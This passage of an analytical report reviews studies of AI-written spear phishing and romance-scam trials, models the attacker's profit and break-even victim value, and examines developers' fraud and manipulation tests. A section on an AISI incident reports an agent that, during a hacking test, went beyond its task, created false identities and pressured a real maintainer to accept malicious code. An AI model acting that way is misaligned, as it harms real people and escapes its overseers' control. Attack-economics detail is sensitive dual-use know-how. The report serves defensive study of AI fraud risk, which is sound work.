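The cutoff for the "long" group was only 656 tokens, or roughly 500 words, and the system read no more than five pages about anyone. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when a capable model reads years of somebody's posts, as AutoProfiler did. But having few public traces evidently didn't protect people. Someone like Solheim, with a staff page and a choir newsletter, would probably fall into one of the groups that clicked most.

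### Warned staff, an open filter and small models

A week before the first phishing email, the university told all staff that an exercise was coming, sent them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues conclude that their click rates are a lower bound, citing another field experiment in which people who had received no such warning clicked more. BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger.

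That is reasonable for the click rates but not necessarily for the advantage of personalization. Training mostly teaches people to recognize generic phishing. If the warning prevented more clicks on generic emails than on personalized ones, the experiment overstated how much personalization helps against unprepared staff.

The university also let the emails through its spam filter, so the experiment measures how people react to messages that reach them. In a separate test, the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. This suggests that the text alone contained little the filter could detect, but filters could still block many of a real attacker's messages for coming from unfamiliar or overused addresses. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the emails had to pass the recipients' filters, which blocked none of the automated ones. The researchers removed or softened control emails that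 filters had caught in pilot tests, which made their spam baseline stronger than everyday spam.

At the German university, the researchers randomly split staff without public data between generic emails written by a human and generic emails written by the model. Of the human's emails, 88% were delivered, compared with only 79% of the model's. This gap is too large to be chance, and the researchers don't explain it. It hardly affects the comparison with personalized emails, which went to other people.

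The choice of models matters more. The researchers used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that ran on a single graphics card, both for privacy and to imitate an attacker who wants to leave no trace with an AI company. In a small side test with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The downloadable models that Wen and Li tested in 2026 are also far more capable than the ones in this study. So the 10.4% is the result of a cheap attack with weak models. Czybik and colleagues treat the human's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but there is no reason a model couldn't beat a person who had seven minutes.

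### Why only one study found parity

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Allowing for sampling error, the human click rate was 0.6 to 1.7 times the automated one among the volunteers and 1.6 to 3.4 times among the university staff, so the ranges barely overlap.

The experts wrote one email and sent it to all the volunteers, whereas the expert who emailed the German staff read about each person and wrote each one a separate email. A model therefore matched a human template in the first experiment and did worse than individually written human emails in the second, and the same model could produce both results.

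The models weren't the same, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the best available in 2024, and the agent using them could keep searching until it had enough material. The small models in the German study had only five pages, some of which described the wrong person. The human in that study used the same pages and still did much better, which suggests that poor judgment about the material hurt the models' results more than the lack of it did.

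When neither the human nor the model researches individuals, their results tend to be close. The two generic emails at the German university got 3.7% and 4.1%. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside the organization, in a trial at another university with about 9,000 employees, and also found that a model's emails could be as effective as a human's. Even the models of that time could therefore write a plausible message, and the harder part, at least for small models, was finding the right facts and choosing among them.

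Neither experiment compared a current model with a human expert when both researched the same people individually, which is the most important missing comparison for measuring uplift. The German experiment showed that one skilled person could beat weak models, and the one with volunteers showed that stronger models could match a good template.

### Later trials

*Artificial Scams*, Maroni's master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano, describes a system that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and started from only an email address. Eight of the 28 students who received personalized emails clicked, compared with one of the 27 who received a generic email. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02), but the two groups weren't comparable. The personalized group had volunteered through a form in cybersecurity and machine-learning courses, so they knew a message might come. The university's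 IT department supplied the generic group from the university's engineering students, who received their email about three weeks later.

Five of the personalized emails in the thesis used the wrong name, and none of them got a click. Maroni concludes that the correct name is essential, which is plausible, but five people are too few to show it. Even if names made no difference, there would be a 16% chance that none of the five clicked. The topic seems to have mattered more. Seven of 14 people clicked when the email's topic matched something on their social media, compared with one of 14 when it didn't. But Maroni didn't assign the topics at random, and people who post openly about their interests may also be more likely to click.

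A separate test of the system on 200 people with personal websites shows how much harder the search is without a stated affiliation. When the system had to choose among several possible names, it was right only half the time. In 86% of cases, the topic fitted the profiles that the system had found, but it fitted the real person in only 51%. Much of that gap comes from profiles of the wrong person.

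Older people are a common target of fraud, but these experiments had not included them. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with the news agency Reuters to email 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. Each person received one to three emails written by chatbots, and 12 people clicked. Reuters reported in *We set out to craft a phishing scam* that about 11% of the seniors clicked. As a share of the 268 emails sent, the click rate was 4.5%.

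Nobody researched the recipients, and the test included no human-written emails for comparison. It therefore shows that some older people click on phishing written by a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how much the chatbot helps an attacker or how much personal details would add. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", although they only opened a link.

The differences between chatbots in this test are also weak evidence that some write more effective emails than others. Meta's model got eight clicks from 91 emails, while ChatGPT got none from 33 and DeepSeek got none from 40. At the average click rate, 33 emails would get no clicks about one time in five. The chatbots also wrote about different topics, so a popular topic could explain Meta's lead.

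Hoxhunt has made the boldest claim about progress. According to SecurityWeek, its AI-written spear phishing was 31% less effective than that of human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. The company calls this a 55% improvement, apparently by adding the two numbers. If the human experts' click rate stayed the same, going from 0.69 to 1.24 times that rate would be an improvement of about 80%. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and relative figures are hard to assess without click rates or sample sizes. An improvement is believable because models got much better over those two years, but Hoxhunt's claim doesn't fill the gap that the two academic experiments left.

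One trial, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), went beyond clicks and tested a longer deception modeled on romance scams. For seven days, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners without knowing that one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About 46% (ten people) did so for the model and 18% (four people) for the human.

The participants also trusted the model more and sent it most of their messages. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which could explain part of the gap. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled also dropped out. Still, this is one of the few experiments to measure whether people did what the deceiver asked. It also suggests that a model's advantage may come partly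 from being able to give every target the same attention, whereas a person who writes to Solheim every day for a week has to neglect other targets.

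## What the attacker saves in time and money

Two of the field experiments also recorded the time and money spent preparing each email. Heiding and colleagues manually researched and wrote emails to four people, which took about 34 minutes per person, 23 for the research and 10 for the email. When their system did the work and a person checked and corrected it, the person spent an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds. Without the checking, an email took no human time and cost about four cents in fees to AI companies. Czybik and colleagues gave their expert seven minutes per email, while their small downloadable models took 45 seconds of machine time, which cost about three cents.

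The two figures for manual work differ nearly fivefold because they depend on how each study was designed, not on how long the job has to take. The 34 minutes come from Heiding and colleagues, who tried to find as much about each person as their system usually did. The seven minutes were a fixed limit, five for research and two for writing. The expert working within that limit still got clicks from 24% of recipients, so a skilled attacker probably doesn't need 34 minutes.

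Czybik and colleagues describe their system as nearly nine times faster than the expert, but this compares a person's working time with a computer's running time. An attacker can do something else while the computer runs, and so saves almost all of the seven minutes of working time. The attacker can also rent ten graphics cards and finish in a tenth of the time for the same money.

Most of the model's cost comes from research. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost of generating one email from already collected posts at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a test with 14 participants, building a profile from social media cost 14 to 18 cents and took about eight and a half minutes. AutoProfiler cost 59 cents per Twitter account in 2024, and the agent that tried to name the owners of Hacker News accounts cost $1 to $4 per attempt. "A few cents" therefore buys only a shallow search,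 and an attacker who wants to know more about Ingrid Solheim can easily spend a hundred times as much.

### Profit per hour

Heiding and colleagues turn their measurements into a model of what phishing earns. Let $m$ be the payoff from a successful deception, $p$ the click rate, and $q$ the conversion rate, the share of clicks that bring in money. Each email takes $t$ hours of work, which the attacker could have spent earning a wage $w$, and has a fixed cost $C$ for the model and for the internet domains that send the mail. Then

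$$\text{profit per hour} = \frac{m\,p\,q - (wt + C)}{t}$$

The published cost formula is $wt - C$, which would make fees increase the profit. The minus sign must be a misprint, because the formula gives the published results only if the fixed cost $C$ is added. Subtracting it would change the $98 in the table below to $104.

The table reproduces one case, with the world average wage and the middle of three conversion rates.

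| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | $136 | $136 |
| Click rate | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Conversion rate | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| Expected revenue per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Fixed cost per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Hourly wage | $2.25 | $2.25 |
| Profit per hour | $1.20 | $98.00 |

The difference in hourly earnings comes entirely from the time each email takes. Automated and manual emails earn within about a cent of each other, and an automated email costs four cents more to send. A person who could research and write an email by hand in one minute would make $101 an hour.

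The result therefore depends heavily on the one minute, which Heiding and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Elsewhere they write that full automation removes all manual time. If the attacker spent 30 seconds on each email, the profit would be $198 an hour, and as the time approaches zero, the hourly profit grows without limit. (The 30 minutes for manual work is also a rounder and lower figure than the 34 they measured.)

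The profit of $98 an hour also depends on having 60 new targets every hour. For an attacker with a fixed list, profit per target is more relevant. After wages, it is $0.60 by hand and $1.63 with automation, so automation multiplies the profit by 2.7 instead of 82. The increase of "up to 50×" in the paper's abstract matches neither ratio. Such ratios are unstable when one of the profits is close to zero.

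A more serious problem is that the 54% click rate and the 30 minutes come from different exercises. The click rate is for a single email that the researchers sent to 24 people, while the 30 minutes is for researching and writing to each person separately. If the single email took half an hour to produce, the time per target was 75 seconds, and the profit would be about $80 an hour. That is nearly as high as the automated result, and a few more recipients would push it higher than that result.

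The same problem affects the control group. Heiding and colleagues count 15 minutes for every copy of the adapted spam, although everyone in the group received the same text and real spammers write one text for thousands of people. This is why generic phishing loses 80 cents an hour in their results.

So the model's large saving is over individually tailored human emails, not over a good template sent to people with similar interests.

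### The smallest victim worth attacking

Setting the profit to zero and solving for the payoff gives the break-even victim value, the smallest sum a successful deception must yield for the attempt to pay:

$$m^* = \frac{wt + C}{p\,q}$$

With the inputs from the table,

$$m^*_{\text{hand}} = \frac{\$1.135}{0.542 \times 0.0235} \approx \$89, \qquad m^*_{\text{automated}} = \frac{\$0.0875}{0.538 \times 0.0235} \approx \$7$$

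Suppose a member of Solheim's choir has an account from which a fraudster could take $40. A fraudster who writes to her by hand loses an average of 63 cents per attempt, so has no financial reason to target her. If the attempt is automated, the fraudster makes an average of 42 cents.

At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, automation lowers the break-even value from about $1,360 to $49. These amounts depend on the wage and the conversion rate, which are both uncertain. The ratio of the two amounts is more reliable, because the conversion rate cancels out if it is the same for both kinds of email. At the world average wage, automation lowers the break-even value about 13-fold whether 1% or 10% of clicks lead to a loss.

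### Cost per click

The German experiment allows a fairer comparison because its expert did write to each person individually. This time the expert's emails worked better, getting more than twice as many clicks.

| | Expert | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 100 | 3,310 |
| Clicks | 24 | 330 |
| Cost per email at $2.25 an hour | $0.26 | $0.03 |
| Cost per click at $2.25 an hour | $1.09 | $0.30 |
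| Cost per email at $34.55 an hour | $4.03 | $0.03 |
| Cost per click at $34.55 an hour | $16.80 | $0.30 |

At the world average wage, the expert's emails cost nearly nine times as much as the models', but each click costs only 3.6 times as much. At the US wage, the expert's emails cost 134 times as much and each click costs 56 times as much. The expert would have to work for about 60 cents an hour to match the models' cost per click.

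These figures favor the models because they include no human work. Czybik and colleagues read every email before sending it, for ethical reasons, and removed four. If an attacker spent one minute supervising each email, a click would cost $0.68 at the lower wage and $6.08 at the higher one. The models would still be cheaper, but only by factors of 1.6 and 2.8.

The expert can still be worth the higher cost per click. For every 100 targets, the expert costs $23 more than the models at the world average wage and gets 14 more clicks. At a conversion rate of 2.35%, those clicks produce about a third of an extra victim. Hiring the expert pays off when a victim yields more than about $70 at the world average wage, or about $1,200 at the US wage. Solheim can approve invoices for far more than that, so a rational attacker with only these weak models would still write to her by hand and use the models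 for the rest of the choir.

### How well the assumptions hold

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a loss, so they used conversion rates from online marketing, which may not apply to fraud. Their low value is 0.6%, the rate for real estate, their middle value is 2.35%, the median across industries, and their high value is 7.9%, the rate for food and beverages.

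*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides some direct evidence, though, because it followed real phishing attacks from the first visit to the fraud. According to a summary by the security-training company PhishingBox, 7.42% of the visitors the researchers could identify suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average within about five days. That is close to the highest of the three marketing rates, and it would reduce the break-even values to $28 by hand and $2 with automation. The figure may be too low, because the researchers couldn't classify more than half of the traffic. But a bank may reverse a fraudulent transaction, so the attacker doesn't always keep the money.

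Attacks also vary widely in their success, which an average doesn't show. Oest and colleagues found that a small group of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims. Most attackers probably have a conversion rate well below the average, and a model that writes better emails won't necessarily fix whatever else they do badly.

The profit model leaves out labour after the click. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge this and say it probably makes their profit estimates too high. If each click requires $h$ hours of further work, such as answering a suspicious reply or using a stolen password before the victim changes it, the break-even value rises by $wh/q$ with or without automation. The next table uses an invented figure of ten minutes per click and the world average wage. At the middle conversion rate, one paying victim requires about 79 emails and 43 clicks.

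| Cost per paying victim | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Labour before the click | $88.38 | $2.96 |
| Model | none | $3.16 |
| Sending domains | $0.79 | $0.79 |
| **Break-even value** | **$89.17** | **$6.91** |
| Ten minutes of labour per click | $15.96 | $15.96 |
| **Break-even value with that labour** | **$105.13** | **$22.87** |

The advantage of automation shrinks from 13-fold to less than fivefold. Profit per hour falls even more sharply, from $98 to about $13, because the attacker now spends most of the day on people who have already clicked.

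Heiding and colleagues also spent about 260 hours building their system, which they value at $16,120 based on the average pay of a US machine-learning engineer ($62 an hour). With the middle conversion rate and the world average wage, an attacker would have to email 9,878 people to earn this back. The researchers add that automation beats manual work for groups of around 5,000 people at any of the three conversion rates, but their own inputs don't support this. Automation increases the profit by about $1.04 per target, so it takes roughly 15,500 targets to recover the $16,120. At 5,000 targets, the manual attacker would have made about $3,000 after 2,500 hours of work, while the automated one would still have a loss of about $8,000.

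The $16,120 development cost is probably too high, because it assumes an American engineer's pay for building the system but only $2.25 an hour for the phisher. If the same person did both jobs at the lower wage, development would cost $585, and the attacker would recover it after about 360 emails. Criminals can also share or sell a finished system, and coding models can now write much of the software. Development cost might keep out a casual fraudster but is unlikely to stop an organized group.

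The $136 payoff is an industry average across everything from worthless passwords to ransomware. Heiding and colleagues assume that the payoff is unrelated to the chance of success, but the people with the most to lose may also have the best protection, such as a bank that calls back before a large transfer. The average would also change as attackers automated. If they already pursue the richest victims, the victims added by automation will yield less than $136, so total profit will grow more slowly than the number of victims.

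Finally, the model doesn't account for defenders' reactions, and Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits may be short-lived. If filters stopped nine emails in ten and nothing else changed, both break-even values would rise tenfold, to about $890 and $69. Neither kind of attack on the choir member with $40 would then be profitable. The two experiments are of little use for estimating how much attackers would have to spend on delivery, because one involved only about a hundred emails, and in the other the university had exempted the sending server from its spam filter.

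Heiding and colleagues calculate that a language model can screen 1,000 emails for $3 to $9. If 1% of them are phishing, the defender pays 34 to 89 cents for each phishing email checked, while the attacker pays about nine cents to produce it. Screening may still save the defender money because each prevented loss is worth much more than the screening costs. The researchers estimate that, even at the lowest conversion rate, screening with GPT-5 pays for itself once 0.69% of emails are phishing.

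Attackers appear to respond to defenses. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026) found that phishing fell by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, and attributes this to stronger controls that push attackers toward fewer, better-targeted campaigns. Zscaler sells such controls and sees only its own customers' traffic. If this explanation is right, counting phishing emails is a poor way to detect the effect of cheaper tailoring, because the number of emails could fall while the damage grows.

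### Breadth and depth together

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make the most general version of the economic argument in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They observe that attackers have had to choose between using the same attack on millions of people and spending heavily to exploit the circumstances of one valuable victim. They argue that language models remove the need to choose, since a program can now read about each victim and adapt to what it finds. Like Hazell, they expect this to expose ordinary people to targeted attacks.

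One way to calculate the value of an attack is to multiply the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtract the cost of developing the attack. Tailoring used to raise the profit per victim but reduce the number of victims, because human time was limited. If a model does the tailoring, both can be high. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) applies the same reasoning to extortion, where automation could make it worthwhile to attack small victims that gangs now ignore.

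Carlini and colleagues describe an attack closely related to tailored phishing. Malware on one person's computer could use a model to read that person's messages, choose the contacts most likely to be fooled, and write to them about familiar subjects in that person's style. Existing malware chooses targets much more crudely, for example by writing to recent contacts. The researchers did not build this attack because they saw no easy way to test it both realistically and ethically, so its success rate is unknown.

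Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses 10% of the revenue. This is right when the attempts are independent, as they are for a thousand strangers, but it is less convincing inside one company or circle of friends. They point out themselves that a single contact who sees through a message may alert the owner of the infected computer and end the whole attack. If Solheim's colleague at the next desk gets an email about a project that doesn't exist, Solheim will probably hear about it.

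The argument also depends on money and working time being what limits the attacker. A criminal whose bank accounts can handle only five victims a week would use the model to find the five richest and would have no reason to target someone with $40, even though that attempt would be profitable on its own. Cheap tailoring puts low-value victims at risk only if criminals can also collect from many more people.

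Carlini and colleagues say that some of these attacks were still too expensive in 2025. They searched half a million emails from the Enron archive for passwords. A conventional tool did this for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100 and found twice as many passwords. By their calculation, the models were worth the extra money if each password was worth more than 40 cents. Finding out that one employee was having an affair required a better model, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. They expected falling prices to make such attacks profitable eventually.

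### What cheaper models would change

Prices have fallen quickly since then. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a science exam for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another did so for 0.04 cents. The rate depends on what one measures, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows to less than fivefold a year once a given level of performance is two years old, and they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

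When a message already costs only cents, reducing its cost further hardly matters. In Heiding and colleagues' calculations, a free language model would lower the victim value at which an attack breaks even from $7 to just under $4 at the world average wage, and from $49 to $46 at the US wage. The attacker's remaining minute of work costs 58 cents at the US wage, more than ten times as much as the language model.

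An attacker would gain more from better models than from cheaper ones. With the small models from the German experiment, a click rate of 10%, a conversion rate of 2.35% and a payoff of $136 bring in about 32 cents per email. Making the models free would save three cents per email, but raising the click rate to the expert's 24% would add 45 cents. Falling prices help indirectly, because they let an attacker buy a stronger model for the same few cents.

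Whether deep research is profitable still depends on its price. If an attacker spends $2 per automated email searching for the target's pseudonymous accounts, and the click rate stays at 54%, the break-even value rises from $7 to $165. That is more than the average payoff, so the search makes sense only for richer victims. If the price fell 13-fold, the search would cost 15 cents and the break-even value would be $19. Developers who want to know whether the next price cut will increase harm should therefore look at tasks that cost dollars per target today, such as linking accounts or reading years of someone's messages.

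For shallow tailoring, research and writing are no longer the largest costs. If each click takes ten minutes of follow-up, that work accounts for $16 of the $23 an automated attacker spends per paying victim, while the language model accounts for only $3. A language model could also do some of the follow-up, as one did in the week-long trial based on romance scams. The attacker would still have to get mail past filters and money out of banks. The profit model includes one cent per email for the first and omits the second.

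## Tests by developers and public institutes

Companies that release language models usually publish system cards, documents that describe a model and its safety tests. The published tests don't show how much a new model would help someone defraud Ingrid Solheim. Most measure a model's absolute ability or its willingness to help, and the few that measure uplift do so for other tasks.

### Meta's simulated victims

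In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta tested whether its Llama 3 models could carry out spear phishing by chat. A language model generated detailed victim profiles, each with an occupation, interests and a cultural background. A model then played each victim in a conversation, while the model under test tried to build rapport and persuade the victim to install malware or leak company secrets.

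A language model also graded 250 conversations for each attacking model. As a check, four people rated ten conversations per model without knowing which model was which. On a scale from 1 (very poor persuasion) to 5 (excellent), GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Four raters and ten conversations per model are too few to separate the top two reliably.

The judge's scores agreed well with the human raters' scores (correlation 0.89). The 95% interval for that figure is 0.81 to 0.94 if it comes from all 50 conversations, but 0.04 to 0.99 if it comes from the five models' average scores, which would be hardly any evidence of agreement. Either way, the human raters were outsiders, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that a real target would have complied.

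Wan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 without safety training. This avoided the common problem of refusals lowering the scores, so the test measured ability alone.

The test didn't measure uplift, because it compared Llama 3 only with other models. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to present a greater risk than models the public could already use. That conclusion doesn't show how much language models as a group add to what fraudsters could do without them. No human con artist chatted with the simulated victims, so nobody knows whether a score of 2.62 is better or worse than a human fraudster would get. The test also left out reconnaissance, because the invented victims had no public traces to research.

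Meta measured uplift for hacking in a separate study. Novices and experts attempted hacking challenges with Llama 3 405B as an assistant, and Meta compared their results with a baseline in which people had search engines. The model didn't significantly raise the share of attacks that participants completed, although novices benefited slightly. Participants' success varied so much that the study could have detected only a large effect.

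*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes both tests, as well as uplift testing for chemical and biological weapons. The methods probably differ for ethical reasons, because a phishing study with human targets has to deceive somebody. Still, the finding of "no significant uplift" applies only to hacking, not phishing.

### Eight models that scam each other

In January 2026, *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated victims on a much larger scale. Eight models played both scammer and victim, and each was paired with every model, including itself. The 18,648 conversations were in English or Chinese, covered ten types of fraud and lasted at most ten turns. The scammer model reported how each conversation had ended, and two trained people checked the reports and corrected any errors.

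| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim recognized the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Neither happened | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The conversation broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Most breakdowns happened because a model's safety rules took effect, so the success rates reflect a model's willingness to scam as well as its ability. As a scammer, Grok 4 succeeded in 3.8% of its Chinese conversations and 8.5% of its English ones. Much of this gap is due to breakdowns, which occurred in 51% of the Chinese conversations and 12% of the English ones. Among conversations that didn't break down, Grok 4 succeeded in 7.7% of the Chinese ones and 9.7% of the English ones.

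Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because the models consistently refused at the first turn. The study therefore did not measure how persuasive those models would be if they took part.

The choice of victim mattered almost as much as the choice of scammer. These are the English results:

| Model | Succeeded as scammer | Fell for the scam as victim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
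| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.4% | 16.5% |

The same eight scammers succeeded 20 times as often against Qwen-Max as against DeepSeek-R1. A developer who uses a single model as the victim could therefore report either a negligible or a worrying success rate for the same attacker.

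The ranking of the scammer models was much more stable than their success rates. The eight models ranked in nearly the same order in both languages (a rank correlation of 0.95). Simulated victims may therefore be useful for comparing models, although the ranking also reflects how often each model's conversations broke down. They are not useful for estimating how many people would lose money, and Yuan and colleagues warn against interpreting the success rates that way.

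### Why a model makes a doubtful victim

Solheim knows which roofs her firm has finished and which suppliers it pays. If a message mentions a job that never happened, she may notice, as participants in *Engineered Persuasion* did when emails named teams that didn't exist. A simulated victim can check a message only against its instructions. The victims in Yuan and colleagues' study were all variations on one ordinary user, with no life story for the scammer to research. Tests with simulated victims are therefore especially poor at measuring what a profile adds to a pretext.

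A model also reads every message in full and answers it, which Solheim may not do. When a simulated scam succeeds, the model has only written that it will comply. A real victim would still have to open the bank's website and send the money, which gives her time to change her mind or ask a colleague.

Developers train models to be helpful, which may make a model that plays the victim gullible, and to recognize fraud, which may make it suspicious. The balance can change with every new version. If a tester replaces last year's victim model with this year's, the attackers' scores may fall even though people are as easy to fool as before. No fixed correction would solve this, because nobody knows the size or even the direction of the bias.

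The persuasion test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) resembles fraud even less. In a word game called MakeMeSay, one model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword. The attacker may not say the word, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, while the older Grok 4 won 13%. Because Grok 4.20 did badly at such a simple game, xAI infers that it poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

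That inference works only if the game requires the same skills as fraud, and there is little reason to think it does. The lower score doesn't clearly show a loss of ability, either. Grok 4.20 beat Grok 4 on seven of the eight other dual-use tests that xAI reports for both models, and it lied less often under pressure (27% of the time, compared with 43% for Grok 4). xAI measured the model's abilities without added safeguards, but training that made it more honest could still have made it less inclined to manipulate. The card contains no test of phishing, reconnaissance or profiling.

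### Real people and their opinions

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which the company recruited 610 people online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a particular position and could use manipulative tactics. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Participants rated their opinions before and after, and the researchers recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

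On most measures, the chatbot changed people's opinions and behavior significantly more than the flashcards did. This is a form of uplift, but the study doesn't show whether the chatbot would outperform a human persuader with the same instructions, because a flashcard can't respond to objections.

Gemini 3 Pro wasn't significantly more effective than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the sample may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. If about half of the 421 people who talked to a chatbot used each model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly 14 percentage points in the share who signed or donated. The results are also a year old, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index now includes a card for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

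*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some chatbots had explicit instructions to manipulate, while others had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive.

How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it changed people's minds. Gemini 3 Pro also used such tactics more often than its predecessor without being measurably more effective. This is a problem for any test that grades transcripts, including Meta's, because the pressure or flattery a judge recognizes in a conversation may not predict whether the target gives in.

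The results also differed between countries and topics. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that success in one domain didn't predict success in another, and that the model was least effective on health. If success with investments doesn't predict success with food supplements, it probably doesn't predict success with an email about a supplier's bank details either.

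The chatbot in these studies argued for a position, whereas a fraudster pretends to be someone else. If Solheim believes the message comes from her supplier, it may not need to be persuasive, because paying suppliers is her job. A model could therefore do badly on a manipulation test and still be very useful for fraud. Akbulut and colleagues also had to avoid causing real harm, so they measured small commitments instead of actual losses.

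### An accidental test on real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after their release, often with their safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, during a hacking test in July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

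AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had internet access and a difficult task, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.

The incident is good evidence that an agent can link reconnaissance, a pretext and contact with the target without a person directing each step. Most developers' tests examine these steps separately or leave some out. The incident is not evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because a single failure is compatible with almost any success rate. AISI planned no comparison with a human attacker and is unsure whether the agent understood that its targets were real, but it concluded that in several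 cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Between hacking and manipulation

The next table compares these tests. Two of them measure uplift, and neither involves a tailored deception.

| Test | Target | Judge | Baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, phishing | A language model | A language model, with a human check | Other models | Absolute ability |
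| Wan and colleagues, hacking | Practice challenges | Share of attacks completed | Search engines | Uplift in hacking |
| Yuan and colleagues | Language models | The scammer model, corrected by people | Other models | Ability mixed with willingness |
| xAI, word game | Grok 3 Mini | The rules of the game | Grok 4 | Ability, perhaps mixed with willingness |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | 610 people | Their own ratings and actions | Flashcards and an older model | Uplift in persuasion |
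| AISI, incident | Real software maintainers | AISI's investigators | None | One unplanned attempt |

One reason for the gap is how developers categorize risks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists cyber offense as one area and persuasion and manipulation as another, and xAI and Google DeepMind divide them similarly. Tailored fraud involves both, but it also requires a profile of the victim, which doesn't clearly fall under either.

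Tests of cyber offense mostly concern software. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarizes their cyber abilities with results from ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, which involve finding or exploiting flaws in programs. Google DeepMind includes reconnaissance among the four skills in its hacking benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the original set. But the company defines reconnaissance as researching information and applying it "in a cybersecurity context", and an agent that can map a company's network may still confuse two people who share a surname.

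Google DeepMind already has a method that would suit fraud. Its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asked experts what each stage had cost, from reconnaissance onward, and estimated how much of that cost AI could remove. Doing the same for a thousand small frauds would come close to measuring what matters to people like Solheim. A list of the most damaging attacks would leave these frauds out because each is too small, even if their total losses were large.

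Weaker models can also go untested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro instead of repeating the assessment, because Flash is less capable. This makes sense for dangers that depend on rare expertise. For fraud, however, a weaker model could provide more uplift if it is much cheaper, particularly for research that costs dollars per target. A developer would need to test success and cost together to find out.

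### What refusal rates measure

How often a model complies with harmful requests depends heavily on the setting. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of several thousand harmful requests in chat, but had a 30% violation rate as an agent on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks that includes fraud and harassment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers fraud in a similar way. OpenAI measured how often the model's answers and actions complied with company policy in cases modeled on real conversations. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests to agents, such as requests to commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test involves no victim and compares Astra with an older model. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, the error rates don't show how often Astra would assist a fraudster in ordinary use.

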